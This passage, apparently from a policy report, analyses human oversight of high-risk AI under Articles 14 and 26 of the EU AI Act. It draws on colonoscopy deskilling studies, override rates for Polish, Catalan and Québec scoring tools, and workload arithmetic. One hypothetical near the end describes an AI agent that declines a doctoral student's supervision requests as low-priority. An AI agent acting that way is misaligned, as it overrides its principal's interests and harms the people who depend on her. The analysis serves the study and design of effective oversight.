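
Experts may also lose skill by using the system. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez reports that after doctors began using such a system routinely, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did *without* AI, down from 28.4%.

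If the drop reflects a real loss of skill, it matters especially for oversight, because an overseer needs that skill to notice when the system misses something. Yet a doctor who always has AI assistance might never notice the loss, and her patients might still be better off than before, since randomised trials show that the assistance raises detection.

However, the study compared two periods, and something other than AI, such as the mix of patients, may have changed between them. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* advises interpreting the finding cautiously. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* raises the possibility of a dependence effect but says it is uncertain whether changes in doctors' focus or gaze explain it. The remedy would depend on the cause, because a doctor who has stopped searching part of the screen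 may need to relearn the habit of searching it, while one who no longer recognises an adenoma needs to relearn how to identify one.

The most direct counter-evidence comes from a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers measured how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. After the AI was removed, it was 36.3%, which did not differ significantly from the rate before AI after adjustment for differences between individual doctors. The six experienced doctors had rates of 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% before, during and after AI use, with no significant change.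 The researchers had expected the doctors to learn from the AI and keep the improvement, but found neither lasting learning nor loss of skill.

This weakens the case for skill loss but does not disprove it. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the first and last phases has a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. Starting from 28.3%, that is compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. Three of the six also did only 100 to 103 colonoscopies with AI, which may be too few for a habit to fade, though the other three did between 213 and 312. The measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, so it could not have shown whether doctors had become worse at finding them.

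Some doctors may learn better with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the work of six endoscopists and concluded that AI in their initial training improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. A sample of six is too small to establish much. Together, the studies make it plausible that routine use of AI sometimes erodes skill, but they do not show how often this happens or how long it lasts.

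### Keeping competence up to date

Even if skill loss turned out to be rare, overseers would still need to keep their competence up to date, because the system changes. A recruiter who knew exactly how the ranking tool failed in March may be wrong about it in June if the provider has retrained it since. Article 26(2) is about the people who carry out the oversight, and it is better read as requiring them to be competent for as long as they have the role. It would be odd if a deployer could satisfy it for years with a certificate of the overseer's competence on her first day.

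Interface recommends that organisations document an assessment of overseers' competence and review it at least once a year and whenever the system changes. It advises against AI literacy certificates for now because there is no validated way to measure AI literacy at work, and existing tests are mostly for students and the general public. A certificate could therefore be evidence that someone finished a course but not that they can oversee an AI system.

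Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians' performance with and without AI, but a loss of skill is hard to detect in a single doctor. To detect a fall in one doctor's adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI from before the decline and another 820 from after it. A yearly check of 50 procedures would probably miss the decline. The hospital would do better to pool results from many doctors, or to test each doctor on recordings in which the adenomas' locations are already known.

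### When the system is better than every available expert

Sterz and colleagues point to an irony in human oversight. Organisations often buy an AI system because it should outperform human experts, and then appoint those same experts to supervise it. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no diagnostic question correctly in 95% of cases and the best available doctor in 85%, and suppose their errors are independent. They will disagree in 18.5% of cases:

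- The system is right and the doctor wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of all cases.
- The doctor is right and the system wrong in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%.

Suppose a doctor is right 85% of the time on a yes-or-no question, an AI system is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the system is right about 77% of the time. If the doctor overrides it whenever she disagrees, relying on her own expertise lowers accuracy from 95% to 85%.

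Domain experts may gain little from a language model even when it outperforms them. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a model from 2023. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant, while the model alone scored 92%. This was a single trial, and written cases exclude much of what a doctor can contribute, such as examining the patient or noticing that the history is incomplete.

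An overseer who is worse than the system on average can still help if she knows in which cases she is better. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 patients have an unusual implant that was missing from the system's training data. The system diagnoses only 40% of these patients correctly, or 80, while the doctor diagnoses 85% correctly, or 170. If she takes over these 200 cases and leaves the rest alone, 90 more patients get a correct diagnosis. To do this, she needs enough subject knowledge to recognise the implant as unusual and enough knowledge of the system to expect it to fail there. Sterz and colleagues mention the hope that humans are better at judging unusual cases, but this is reasonable only where the overseer can tell such cases apart from those in which she merely disagrees with the system.

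An overseer can check a system's predictions against actual outcomes. A loan officer who predicts defaults less accurately than a credit model can still count how many borrowers defaulted and notice when the model becomes less accurate. This works less well for rejected applicants, because nobody learns whether they would have repaid.

Human competence in law and values may be the hardest kind for a better system to replace, because accuracy does not determine what the system should predict or which errors are worse. A credit model could be more accurate than any loan officer partly because it uses postcodes, which may stand in for ethnic origin. A loan officer can object to this without being better at predicting defaults. Similarly, a system may correctly identify the treatment most likely to prolong a patient's life when the patient would prefer to spend the remaining time at home.

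Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that oversight may sometimes not be humanly possible. If a system's remaining risk consists of individual errors that no available person can recognise in time, hiring a more qualified expert will not make the oversight effective. The provider would have to reduce the risk in another way, for instance by limiting the system to cases where people can check the result, or accept that the system does not meet Article 14.

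## Authority and freedom to depart from the output

An expert who recognises a wrong output can prevent harm only if she is able to do something about it. Sterz and colleagues call this ability causal power, and its most visible sign is a button marked "override". In a real workplace, causal power has four layers, and the button is only the first:

- A technical means: the software lets the overseer change an output or stop the system.
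- Formal permission: the organisation's rules allow her to use that means.
- Practical freedom: using it does not bring a sanction, or so much extra work that a normal person would leave it alone.
- A lasting effect: the change reaches whoever acts on the decision, and nothing later undoes it.

A claimant may still go without money after a benefits officer notices that the system has wrongly stopped a payment. The officer may have no button to restore it, or the button may be restricted to team leaders. He may have to fill in a four-page form before he can press it, while his queue grows. Or he may restore the payment, but the system recalculates the score from the same wrong data the next night and stops it again. A missing button is mostly the provider's fault, while the form and the rule about team leaders are the agency's.

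Practical freedom is harder to place in the definition by Sterz and colleagues than the rest. They count an unattractive option as a real one, so the officer with the four-page form still has causal power. They would probably treat his difficulty partly as a problem of self-control, which requires that overseers be free in their actions "in a relevant sense". For an authority inspecting the agency, how the difficulty is classified matters less than whether he can correct the mistake on an ordinary working day.

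### Options that change nothing

Sterz and colleagues describe pseudo-options that include broken stop buttons and workplaces that disregard the overseer's actions by default. A recruiter might click "disagree" next to a ranking, but this only adds a comment that nobody reads before the rejection goes out. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

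The option to object is real if a well-founded objection would change the result, even if a particular objection is rejected. For example, if a recruiter objects to an AI system's ranking and her manager reads her comment and opens the file before upholding the ranking, her objection had a fair chance. A company whose managers have rejected all of the last 200 objections should be able to show that the managers looked at them.

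An override can change a system's records without affecting the person being assessed. According to Euronews (2024), Spanish judges deciding on parole typically receive a report on the prisoner, which in Catalonia includes the conclusions of RisCanvi, a tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Suppose a psychologist lowered a prisoner's rating from high to medium, but the report still gave the original rating. The override would change the prison's database but nothing for the prisoner. If the report gave both ratings and her reasons, the psychologist would have a real option to override the tool, even though the judge could still prefer the original rating.

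### What points (d) and (e) require

Article 14(4)(d), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that overseers be enabled "to decide, in any particular situation," not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The verb "decide" suggests more than a chance to propose a change to someone else. The listed powers also differ in what they demand:

- Not using the system requires another way of doing the work. If the supermarket chain has no procedure for applications except the ranking, its recruiter cannot exercise this power.
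- Disregarding an output means giving it no weight, which is enough if the output is only a recommendation.
- Overriding it means putting a different result in its place.
- Reversing it means undoing an output that has already taken effect.

Because the powers are joined by "or", a system need not always offer all of them, but the overseer needs the one that fits what the output does. If the benefits system stops payments by itself, disregarding the score doesn't help anyone, so the officer needs a way to reverse the stop. The word "reverse" is also the best support in the text for requiring a lasting effect, because if the payment stops again the next night, the officer has hardly reversed anything.

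Under point (e), stopping the system must bring it to a halt "in a safe state", and what is safe depends on the system. For the benefits agency, halting every payment would make things worse. In a safe state, existing payments would presumably continue and new suspensions would wait for a person's decision. The provider and the agency have to settle this beforehand, because an officer cannot redesign the system while stopping it in an emergency.

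Both points govern how the provider supplies the system, but only the deployer can give its staff permission to use the button. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "authority". Article 14(4) does not use the word, but Article 14(5) does, for the two people who verify a biometric match. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) also describes the human in an intervention as someone with the competence and authority to potentially change the output.

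On the most natural reading, an overseer has the necessary authority if she is actually allowed to use the powers in (d) and (e) that her task requires. If the supermarket chain forbids its recruiter to invite anyone from outside the top 100, the software company may have complied with Article 14, but the chain has probably breached Article 26(2). It is less clear whether authority also includes the practical freedom to use those powers. Someone who expects a disciplinary meeting after every override has only formal authority, so the term arguably requires freedom from such sanctions. The extra work that an override creates fits better under the "necessary support" that the deployer must also provide.

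Overseers can divide the necessary powers between them. In a national benefits system with 300 officers, it would be strange to let each officer halt the whole system. An officer can have authority over individual payments while the head of the department has authority over the system, provided that the officer can reach her soon enough for her to intervene effectively.

### Written reasons and a superior's approval

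Many organisations want officials to explain why they departed from a system's output. Written reasons help the organisation find faults in the system and notice officials who override it for bad motives. Article 14(4)(d) does not forbid asking for them. Requiring reasons only for departures is a problem, however, because it makes agreeing with the system the easier choice.

Suppose the benefits officer has 90 cases in a working day of 450 minutes, or five minutes for each. Agreeing with an output takes one click, but overriding it requires a written justification that takes ten minutes, the time allotted to two cases. If nine of the 90 outputs are wrong, justifying all nine overrides takes 90 minutes, a fifth of his day. He is still free to override any output, but if he wants to finish on time, he will accept the doubtful ones.

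A rule that requires officers to give reasons for departing from the output is probably compatible with point (d) if the reasons can be short and the agency allows time for them when it sets caseloads. It is not compatible if giving reasons is so burdensome that an ordinary officer would regularly accept outputs he believes are wrong. A fairer rule would require brief reasons for every decision that harms the claimant, whether or not it follows the system. Someone who loses an income because the officer agreed with the score needs an explanation at least as much as someone who keeps it because the officer disagreed. However, officers may paste in the same sentence whenever they agree, so the agency would have to check some of the reasons.

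Requiring a superior's approval before a departure takes effect is harder to defend, because the officer can then only propose one. The superior sees only the cases that the officer sends up, which weakens the argument that she is the overseer or that the two of them oversee as a team. The arrangement also works only if she is available and really considers those cases, and the output stands until she answers.

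The Act's two-person rule for biometric matches requires a second person to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but not before anyone disregards it. The rule covers only one type of system, so it cannot settle whether departing from an output should need approval in others. But it shows that the legislators did not regard departing from an output as the step that naturally needs approval.

Prior approval may still be proportionate if a mistaken departure could cause serious and irreversible harm, for example if a single official could release a prisoner whom a tool rates as dangerous. In most offices, it would be enough for overrides to take effect at once and for the superior to review a sample of them afterwards.

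Some rules allow departures from the output in only one direction. VioGén, a Spanish police system, estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. Under the rules in use in 2022, officers could raise the estimated level if circumstances not covered by the form made this necessary to protect her, but they could not lower it. The rule guards against underestimating the risk, which can cost a life. But overestimating it can lead to restrictions on a man who poses no danger, and an officer who recognises this cannot lower the level. A complete ban on lowering it is difficult to reconcile with the Act's phrase "any particular situation". Requiring a second officer's agreement to lower the level would protect the woman almost as well and let the police correct overestimates.

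### How often people override

Published override rates from systems in real use are rare, and no new ones seem to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The best-documented rate comes from Poland, where job centres used a scoring tool from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The tool was fairly simple and might not count as AI under the Act, but staff could accept or override its output, as an overseer can under Article 14. The result mattered because people in the third profile, roughly one third of the total, could get very little help.

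Counsellors had the technical means and formal permission to change the profile that the tool assigned. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that 49.3% of counsellors did so at least once, but that they changed only 0.58% of all profiles.

In practice, staff lacked the freedom to depart from the tool's output. They had to type a justification for each change, and the software warned them that it recorded all changes, which the ministry could check. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, so a five-minute justification would have nearly doubled the time for a case. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* also reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, adds that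 the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

The figure of 0.58% nevertheless understates how much the counsellors decided for themselves. They entered many of the answers the tool used to calculate the profile, and these often did not fit the options on the screen. Homelessness, for example, was missing from the 22 possible reasons for difficulty in finding work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe a counsellor who entered "too much competition" when a homeless person's main problem was the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Their later article, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), found that staff who were critical of the algorithm still hesitated to override it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it, which the override rate does not capture.

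Catalan prisons have used the RisCanvi algorithm since 2009, but apparently no one has published a measurement of how often staff agree with its results. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes an official at the Catalan justice department, who estimates that the algorithm's result matches that of the validators, the roughly 100 staff who check it, "in 95% of cases, if not more". Some of this agreement is to be expected, because professionals interview the prisoners and enter the risk factors themselves. For example, a psychologist who has recorded a history of violence and a drug problem has reason to expect a high rating.

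The Eticas Foundation, which has examined RisCanvi from outside, writes that staff seem to accept the result by default in most cases. Martínez Cristóbal, a legal scholar, argues that automation bias has led professionals using tools such as RisCanvi and VioGén to disregard their own judgement. Either may be right, but neither conclusion follows from an agreement rate of 95%.

In Québec, by contrast, overrides were common. Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, studied a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending among young people in the justice system. In a sample of 597, professionals overrode the result in 32.5% of cases, more than fifty times the Polish rate. Nearly all of these overrides raised the risk level, and professionals lowered it in only about 2% of cases.

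### Why a low rate proves so little

An override rate combines how often the system is wrong, how many of its errors the overseers correct, and how many correct outputs they change by mistake. An organisation would want to know each of these separately. Suppose three offices each handle 10,000 cases and override 1% of them.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
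| Errors that staff correct | 90 | 100 | 20 |
| Correct outputs that staff change by mistake | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Total overrides | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 20 | 1,900 | 2,060 |

The ministry responsible for Offices A, B and C would see the same 1% override rate in all three. Office A has a good system and attentive staff. Office B's staff override only when they are certain, and they miss 95% of the errors. Office C's choice of which outputs to override is no better than random.

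The Polish rate does not show that the system was good either. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, analysed the tool statistically and found that it did not meet basic methodological standards for data quality or for the choice and use of its model. According to AlgorithmWatch, 80% of job centres said in a government evaluation that the system should change. But these findings do not prove that counsellors approved profiles without checking them, because some may have corrected the input before the tool produced a profile.

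An audit in Catalonia allows a rough estimate of how many wrong RisCanvi ratings validators could accept with a 95% agreement rate. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) compared the tool's ratings with what prisoners later did. With the full version of the tool, 72% of those who went on to reoffend violently had not received a high rating, and 10% of those who did not had received one. About 7% of the released prisoners in the data reoffended violently. Out of 1,000 prisoners, 49 of the 68 violent reoffenders would therefore have had a low or medium rating, and 93 of the other 932 would have had a high one. In hindsight, about 14% of all ratings were wrong. If validators departed from only 5% of all ratings, they accepted at least 9% that were wrong, even if every departure was a correction.

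The validators were not necessarily careless. The official's estimate covered several kinds of risk, and a medium rating can be reasonable even if the person later reoffends. Perhaps no one could have predicted most of these offences. To find out, Catalonia would need the validators' final ratings as well as the algorithm's. The audit's error rates cover only the algorithm's results, not what staff then did under the protocol. Dribia recommends systematically recording whether prisoners reoffend and reporting on accuracy and bias at least every six months.

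Deployers of other systems would need similar data. The most important is an independent check of a random sample of cases, including those in which the overseer agreed with the system, because overrides alone don't show which errors she missed. It also helps to know whether she opened the file, how long she spent on it, and whether a superior or the system later undid her decision. Deployers can also compare offices, since a national average hides the differences between them. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer was the ultimate decision-maker in many parts of Poland, while elsewhere it was only one part of the assessment. If staff enter the data, the deployer should look for answers that they changed just before the system calculated its result.

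### When overrides make decisions worse

Overseers who are free to depart from an output can use that freedom badly. This criticism usually starts from *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021). As Sterz and colleagues summarise it, Green examined 41 policy documents and found little evidence that people and algorithms reliably decide better together than either would alone. People follow bad outputs and override accurate ones. Requiring human oversight may then mainly make a flawed system look acceptable.

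Gaube and colleagues (2026) accept that oversight can introduce errors and biases, citing studies from 2019 and 2025. The findings from Québec are consistent with this. Parent and colleagues found, as earlier studies had, that overriding the tool did not improve its predictions of reoffending. Professionals changed almost a third of the results, mostly to a higher risk level, which exposed many young people to being treated as more dangerous.

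Upward and downward overrides were related differently to the young people's sociodemographic characteristics and criminal history. This does not establish prejudice, since the groups may have differed in relevant ways that the tool missed. But criminal history already counts towards the tool's score, so a professional who makes an upward override because of it may be counting it twice.

Poland is a clearer example of harmful discretion. A counsellor departed from the tool's result by putting every homeless person in the third profile, so people in great need lost access to most support. They could not appeal, and many did not know they had a profile. Official training materials encouraged suspicion by telling staff they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and answers.

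This evidence is a reason to guide how people use their authority to override the system, but it does not show that they should have none. The override also lets them respond to failures that nobody foresaw, such as an update that suddenly gives every applicant from one town a score of zero. A recruiter may also need to reject an accurate ranking because it discriminates.

Good criteria can tell overseers what kind of fact justifies a departure. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, about a risk tool for adult offenders, gives two examples. An evaluator might raise the risk level if something the tool does not measure is driving a person's offending, or lower it if a person with a high score is physically incapacitated. In both cases, the evaluator relies on a fact that the score leaves out and that a colleague can check. The Polish criterion about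 a person's attitude does not allow such a check.

However, the criteria must not be an exhaustive list. If the benefits officer could override only for a data error, an illness or a protected address, he could not act when the system failed in another way, and point (d) refers to *any* particular situation. The agency could list the usual grounds and add "another relevant fact, namely", followed by a space for one sentence. It could then compare overrides across officers and groups of claimants, and let claimants challenge the result. Gaube and colleagues similarly define oversight broadly enough that people should intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions indicate a need to.

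Whether such guidance improves overrides has to be tested, and the answer may differ between workplaces. If an agency finds that its officers still worsen more decisions than they improve, it can retrain or replace them, or ask them to concentrate on the kinds of cases where they do improve decisions. It cannot simply remove the override and call the result effective oversight. If none of this helps, the agency should ask whether the system is suitable for the task at all. Green would ask that earlier. According to Sterz and colleagues, his work has prompted calls for institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone requires them to.

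## Timing: before, during and after use

Oversight is timely if the overseer can intervene before an output takes effect, or while she can still reverse its effects. A visa officer may have the authority to cancel a wrongful refusal, but if she does so after the wedding the applicant wanted to attend, she is too late. One could treat timeliness as part of causal power, since an override that comes too late achieves nothing. It deserves separate treatment because the same override can be effective at first and useless a few days later.

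### How long an intervention remains possible

Suppose the visa system proposes a refusal on 1 June, the letter goes out on 3 June, and the wedding is on 20 June. An officer who opens the file on 2 June can prevent the refusal. On 10 June she can still reverse it, which helps if the applicant has enough time to book a flight. On 25 June she can only clear the applicant's record, which may help with the next application. One output can therefore have several deadlines, and the system may not record the one that matters most to the applicant.

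The officer has to reach the case, understand it, decide and act before the harm becomes irreversible. In a moving car she would have seconds, and might need all of them to understand the situation. In a visa office she has days, but the file may be in a queue for most of them.

A log that records only the override does not show this difference. The entry "refusal overridden, 25 June" looks like successful oversight to anyone who doesn't check it against the date of the wedding. A commenter in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, argues that points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4) assume that the person still has time to intervene. The commenter adds that most software can show that someone overrode a decision, but much less of it can show that the decision was still reversible at that moment. The comment offers no evidence for this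 claim about software, but the distinction is a good one.

### Three modes and three layers

Baum and Laux distinguish three temporal modes for a human on the loop:

- In synchronous oversight, she can intervene before an individual output takes effect. The typical case is a person watching a dashboard.
- In asynchronous oversight, she reviews the system periodically, for instance through daily logs or weekly audits, and changes how it behaves from then on.
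- In anticipatory oversight, she sets limits before the system operates and revises them in the light of what it does.

The first two modes differ in whether the output has already taken effect when a person reviews it, however much time has passed. If the visa office holds all refusals from Monday until an officer reviews them on Friday, her review is synchronous. If the system emails refusals immediately and the officer reviews each one a minute later, her review is asynchronous. Only the synchronous overseer can change a particular decision before it takes effect, while the other two modes act on the process that produces decisions.

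The officer who reverses the refusal on 10 June does not quite fit either category. She is too late for synchronous oversight because the output has already taken effect. But Baum and Laux describe asynchronous oversight as aiming at the system's future behaviour, and she is correcting this very decision. Article 14(4)(d) can cover what she does, because it includes the power to "reverse" an output. When assessing timeliness, it seems best to group her with the synchronous overseer as long as the applicant can still travel.

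Anticipatory oversight must also be distinguished from design, since every design choice limits what a system will do later. Baum and Laux count a choice as oversight only if it is made within the system's operational life, concerns a specific deployment, and remains open to revision. A visa office that sends every application involving a child to an officer and reconsiders this rule each quarter is exercising anticipatory oversight, whereas a developer who permanently builds the same rule into the software is only designing the system.

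Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers, based more on who intervenes and on what than on timing. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report. In the systemic layer, a designer notices the model's performance drifting across many patients and eventually retrains it. In the compliance layer, a compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining. The first two layers correspond roughly to synchronous and asynchronous oversight. The third is harder to place because the paper defines it as real-time monitoring, but an officer working from patient reports will usually learn of a problem after it has happened.

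### Emergency braking and taking over control

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 14 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car covers that distance in about a second, so a driver who needs a second and a half to react can neither approve nor veto the emergency braking. The remaining means of control is Baum and Laux's sensitivity setting, perhaps within a range that the law prescribes. If the setting is too sensitive, the car will brake for a plastic bag and may be hit from behind. Someone therefore has to review the false alarms from time to time and reconsider the setting. This can be good oversight of the braking system even though nobody oversees any single instance of braking.

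Other systems rely on a human to take over when the automation reaches its limits. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes the 2018 crash in the United States that killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die because of a self-driving car. The car alerted its operator to take back control 0.2 seconds before the collision. At 60 km/h, a car travels just over three metres in that time.

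The operator could have taken over at any point in the journey, and the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes. The magazine suggests that this was long enough for the operator to become complacent, which would make attention a problem as well as timing. A single crash cannot show how long people usually need to take over, but a 0.2-second warning is too short on any plausible estimate, because a person who has stopped following the traffic must first work out what is happening. A provider that relies on the human to take over must design the system to warn much earlier or, where that isn't possible, to reach a safe state by itself.

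### Four hundred cases in a day

In an office, the decisive limit is usually the workload. An overseer with 400 outputs to check in a 7.5-hour day has 67.5 seconds for each. If reading a file takes six minutes, she can check 75 cases independently, just under 19% of the total, and has no time for the other 325. Checking all 400 would take 40 hours, so the office would need six overseers.

If the outputs wait for her review, the backlog grows by 325 cases a day. After five days it is 1,625 cases, more than 21 days' work, and visa applicants start to miss weddings because their cases are undecided. If the outputs do not wait, 325 decisions a day take effect unread. She could also approve all 400 by spending 67.5 seconds on each, which would keep the queue short and make the statistics look good, but she would be rubber-stamping most of them.

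The office can use her time better by holding only the outputs that do the most harm if they are wrong. Suppose 15% of the outputs are refusals, and the office lets approvals take effect immediately. She then has 60 refusals to read, which takes six hours, and can spend the remaining 90 minutes on a random sample of 15 approvals. This makes sense if the main risk is to applicants' rights, but less so if the office is worried about people who should not get a visa, because nearly all mistaken approvals will go unchecked.

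She could instead skim every output for 20 seconds and read the most doubtful files in full. Skimming all 400 takes 8,000 seconds, which leaves time to read 52 files. If 20 outputs are wrong, a random selection of 75 files would contain about four of the errors. The 52 doubtful files might contain ten, but only if she can spot signs of the errors in 20 seconds, as she could with a misplaced comma but not with an employer's false report of wages.

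Field evidence also suggests that time pressure weakens oversight, but it does not isolate the effect. Staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme often skipped proper review under volume targets, and Polish job counsellors, whose interviews averaged about five minutes, changed very few of the computer's profiles. However, the counsellors also had to justify each change and feared their supervisors, so more time alone might not have led them to make many more changes.

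Articles 14 and 26 do not specify how many overseers are needed, except that two people must verify a remote biometric match. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, an analysis of the provisional agreement on the Act, note that the agreement leaves unclear how many qualified people a deployer must assign. Gaube and colleagues count available time among the organisational factors that oversight depends on, and in their hospital example they include the time staff have to review AI outputs. A provider could make adequate staffing easier to enforce by stating in its instructions how long a proper check takes. An authority could then use that figure and the daily number of cases to check whether a deployer has assigned enough overseers.

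### Credit scores that look fair one at a time

More staff would not help with a problem that is invisible in individual cases. Suppose a bank's credit model approves 60% of applicants from one ethnic group and 50% from another, although the two groups have similar incomes and debts. The bank receives 50 applications a week from each group. An employee who reads every refusal may find a defensible reason in each, such as a short credit history or a recent move.

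The difference shows up only in the totals. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the bank needs about 390 applications from each group, which takes almost eight weeks. By the end of the eighth week, the model has refused 200 people from the second group, about 40 more than it would have refused at the first group's rate. Nobody can tell which 40 they are, so the bank would have to reassess all 200. Some will no longer need the loan, or will have taken a more expensive one elsewhere.

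Gaube and colleagues give the monitoring of group fairness as an example of longer-term oversight, which works on aggregate data over days or weeks to prevent *future* harm. The bank can do this once the model is running. But if it has an archive of past applications, it can also run the model on 400 from each group before any customer receives a score. It will probably find the same difference then, before anyone needs to be compensated. It still has to monitor the model in use, because the model or the applicants may change later, and the archive may not resemble the bank's current customers.

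### What "in use" means in Article 14(1)

Article 14(1), in the European Commission's text, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use". Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, examines the Commission's original proposal and treats when oversight must happen as a separate question from what people must oversee and who must do it.

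The phrase can be read narrowly or widely. On the narrow reading, a system is in use only while it is processing cases, so a monthly audit falls outside the period. On the wide reading, the period runs from the first use to the last, so the audit falls within it. The word "period" favours the wide reading. In the ordinary sense, a visa system that an authority has used for three years is still "in use" when it is idle overnight.

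*AI-Based Decision-Making and the Human Oversight Requirement Under the AI Act* reads Article 14 more strictly, as requiring continuous oversight. This is convincing if it means that someone must be able to step in whenever the system could do harm. But requiring someone to watch at every moment would go beyond the text, which says that people "can" oversee the system. For example, when the visa office holds its refusals until morning, no applicant is worse off because no officer was watching overnight.

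Griesel and Matschak accept that the wording seems to confine oversight to the time of use, but point out that the measures are largely technical and organisational, so they must play a part in the design before anyone uses the system. This is right, and it also follows from the words "designed and developed". They regard the stop button as the logical end of oversight, because a stopped system is no longer active and all that remains is to analyse the error from the records. This view suits physical machines better than office work. If the officer stops the visa system at noon, the morning's refusals are still in the post, and she may have several hours to recall them.

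Under the wide answer, audits and limits that people revise between runs can count as oversight, but neither is necessarily enough on its own. Griesel and Matschak recount that the Commission's early plans, in 2020, listed four forms of human oversight: reviewing an output before it takes effect, reviewing it afterwards with the power to revise it, monitoring the system with the power to intervene in real time, and building limits into the design. A company might infer that any one of them is enough.

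Article 14(4) makes this hard to defend. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to monitor the system's operation, override an output "in any particular situation" and interrupt the system. Someone who wrote the rules a year ago and then moved to another department can do none of this. An auditor who only submits a monthly report can detect anomalies but cannot override an output. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* makes the related point that "human in command" arrangements, where a person has general control over how an organisation uses AI, cover the system's aggregate operation and not the specific process.

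The words "appropriate and proportionate" allow exceptions. Emergency braking illustrates how far these might reach, although Article 14 does not apply directly to road vehicles. A power to override a single braking event would be pointless because no one could use it in time. It would still make sense for a person to be able to switch the function off and see the record of false alarms, so oversight would involve more than a setting chosen in advance.

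The credit model needs audits because of its effect on groups, but an applicant whose income the bank has entered wrongly also needs someone who can correct the refusal while she can still use the loan. Most plausibly, "effectively" requires whichever modes of oversight can address the remaining risks in time, and many high-risk systems will need more than one.

### Setting rules in advance for AI agents

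The case for anticipatory oversight is strongest for AI agents. Baum and colleagues argue that reacting to what an agent does has limits. In their example, a research-group lead cannot approve every message without defeating the purpose of her agent, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may discover a harm only after it has happened. If the agent declines low-priority meetings and treats requests for supervision as low-priority, each refusal looks reasonable, but a doctoral student could go two months without supervision.

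They propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, setting out rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter over to her. For instance, the agenda might require the agent never to send unpublished findings outside the group, to put supervision ahead of routine meetings, and to refer any message from a journalist to her. After each period of work, she compares the agent's actions with the agenda and revises the agenda.

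Baum and colleagues draw on Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes and learns from the result. The more autonomous the machine, the less the supervisor can monitor it without defeating its purpose, so more of her work has to come before and after use. A manager who delegates to an employee is in a similar position, but the employee has had professional training and can ask what the manager meant. An agent may lack that shared background, so its supervisor has to spell out much more.

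They present this as a complement to reactive oversight and argue that it is compatible with Article 14. Being able to compare the agent's actions with the agenda helps the overseer understand and monitor the system under point (a). An agenda that expresses reasons helps her interpret the output, as point (c) requires. Being able to revise the agenda, together with technical barriers and handovers, supports her powers to override and stop the system under points (d) and (e).

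The last link is the weakest because revising a rule changes what the agent does next, whereas point (d) concerns a particular situation. She can stop a particular message only through a handover, and handovers work only in situations that she or the designer foresaw. If no rule covers journalists and nothing else triggers a handover, the message to the journalist goes out. The mapping also omits point (b), on automation bias, although a person who has written a careful agenda may be especially inclined to trust an agent that appears to follow it.

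By contrast, *Article 14 at runtime*, a user post on the Commission's forum, argues that organisations must be able to show oversight for each action, because an agent can pass every check before deployment and still cause loss through a sequence of individually harmless actions. Recording each action is sensible and would help with the later inspection. Requiring a human to review each one would bring back the problem that Baum and colleagues started with, and might not reveal harm that arises only from the sequence.

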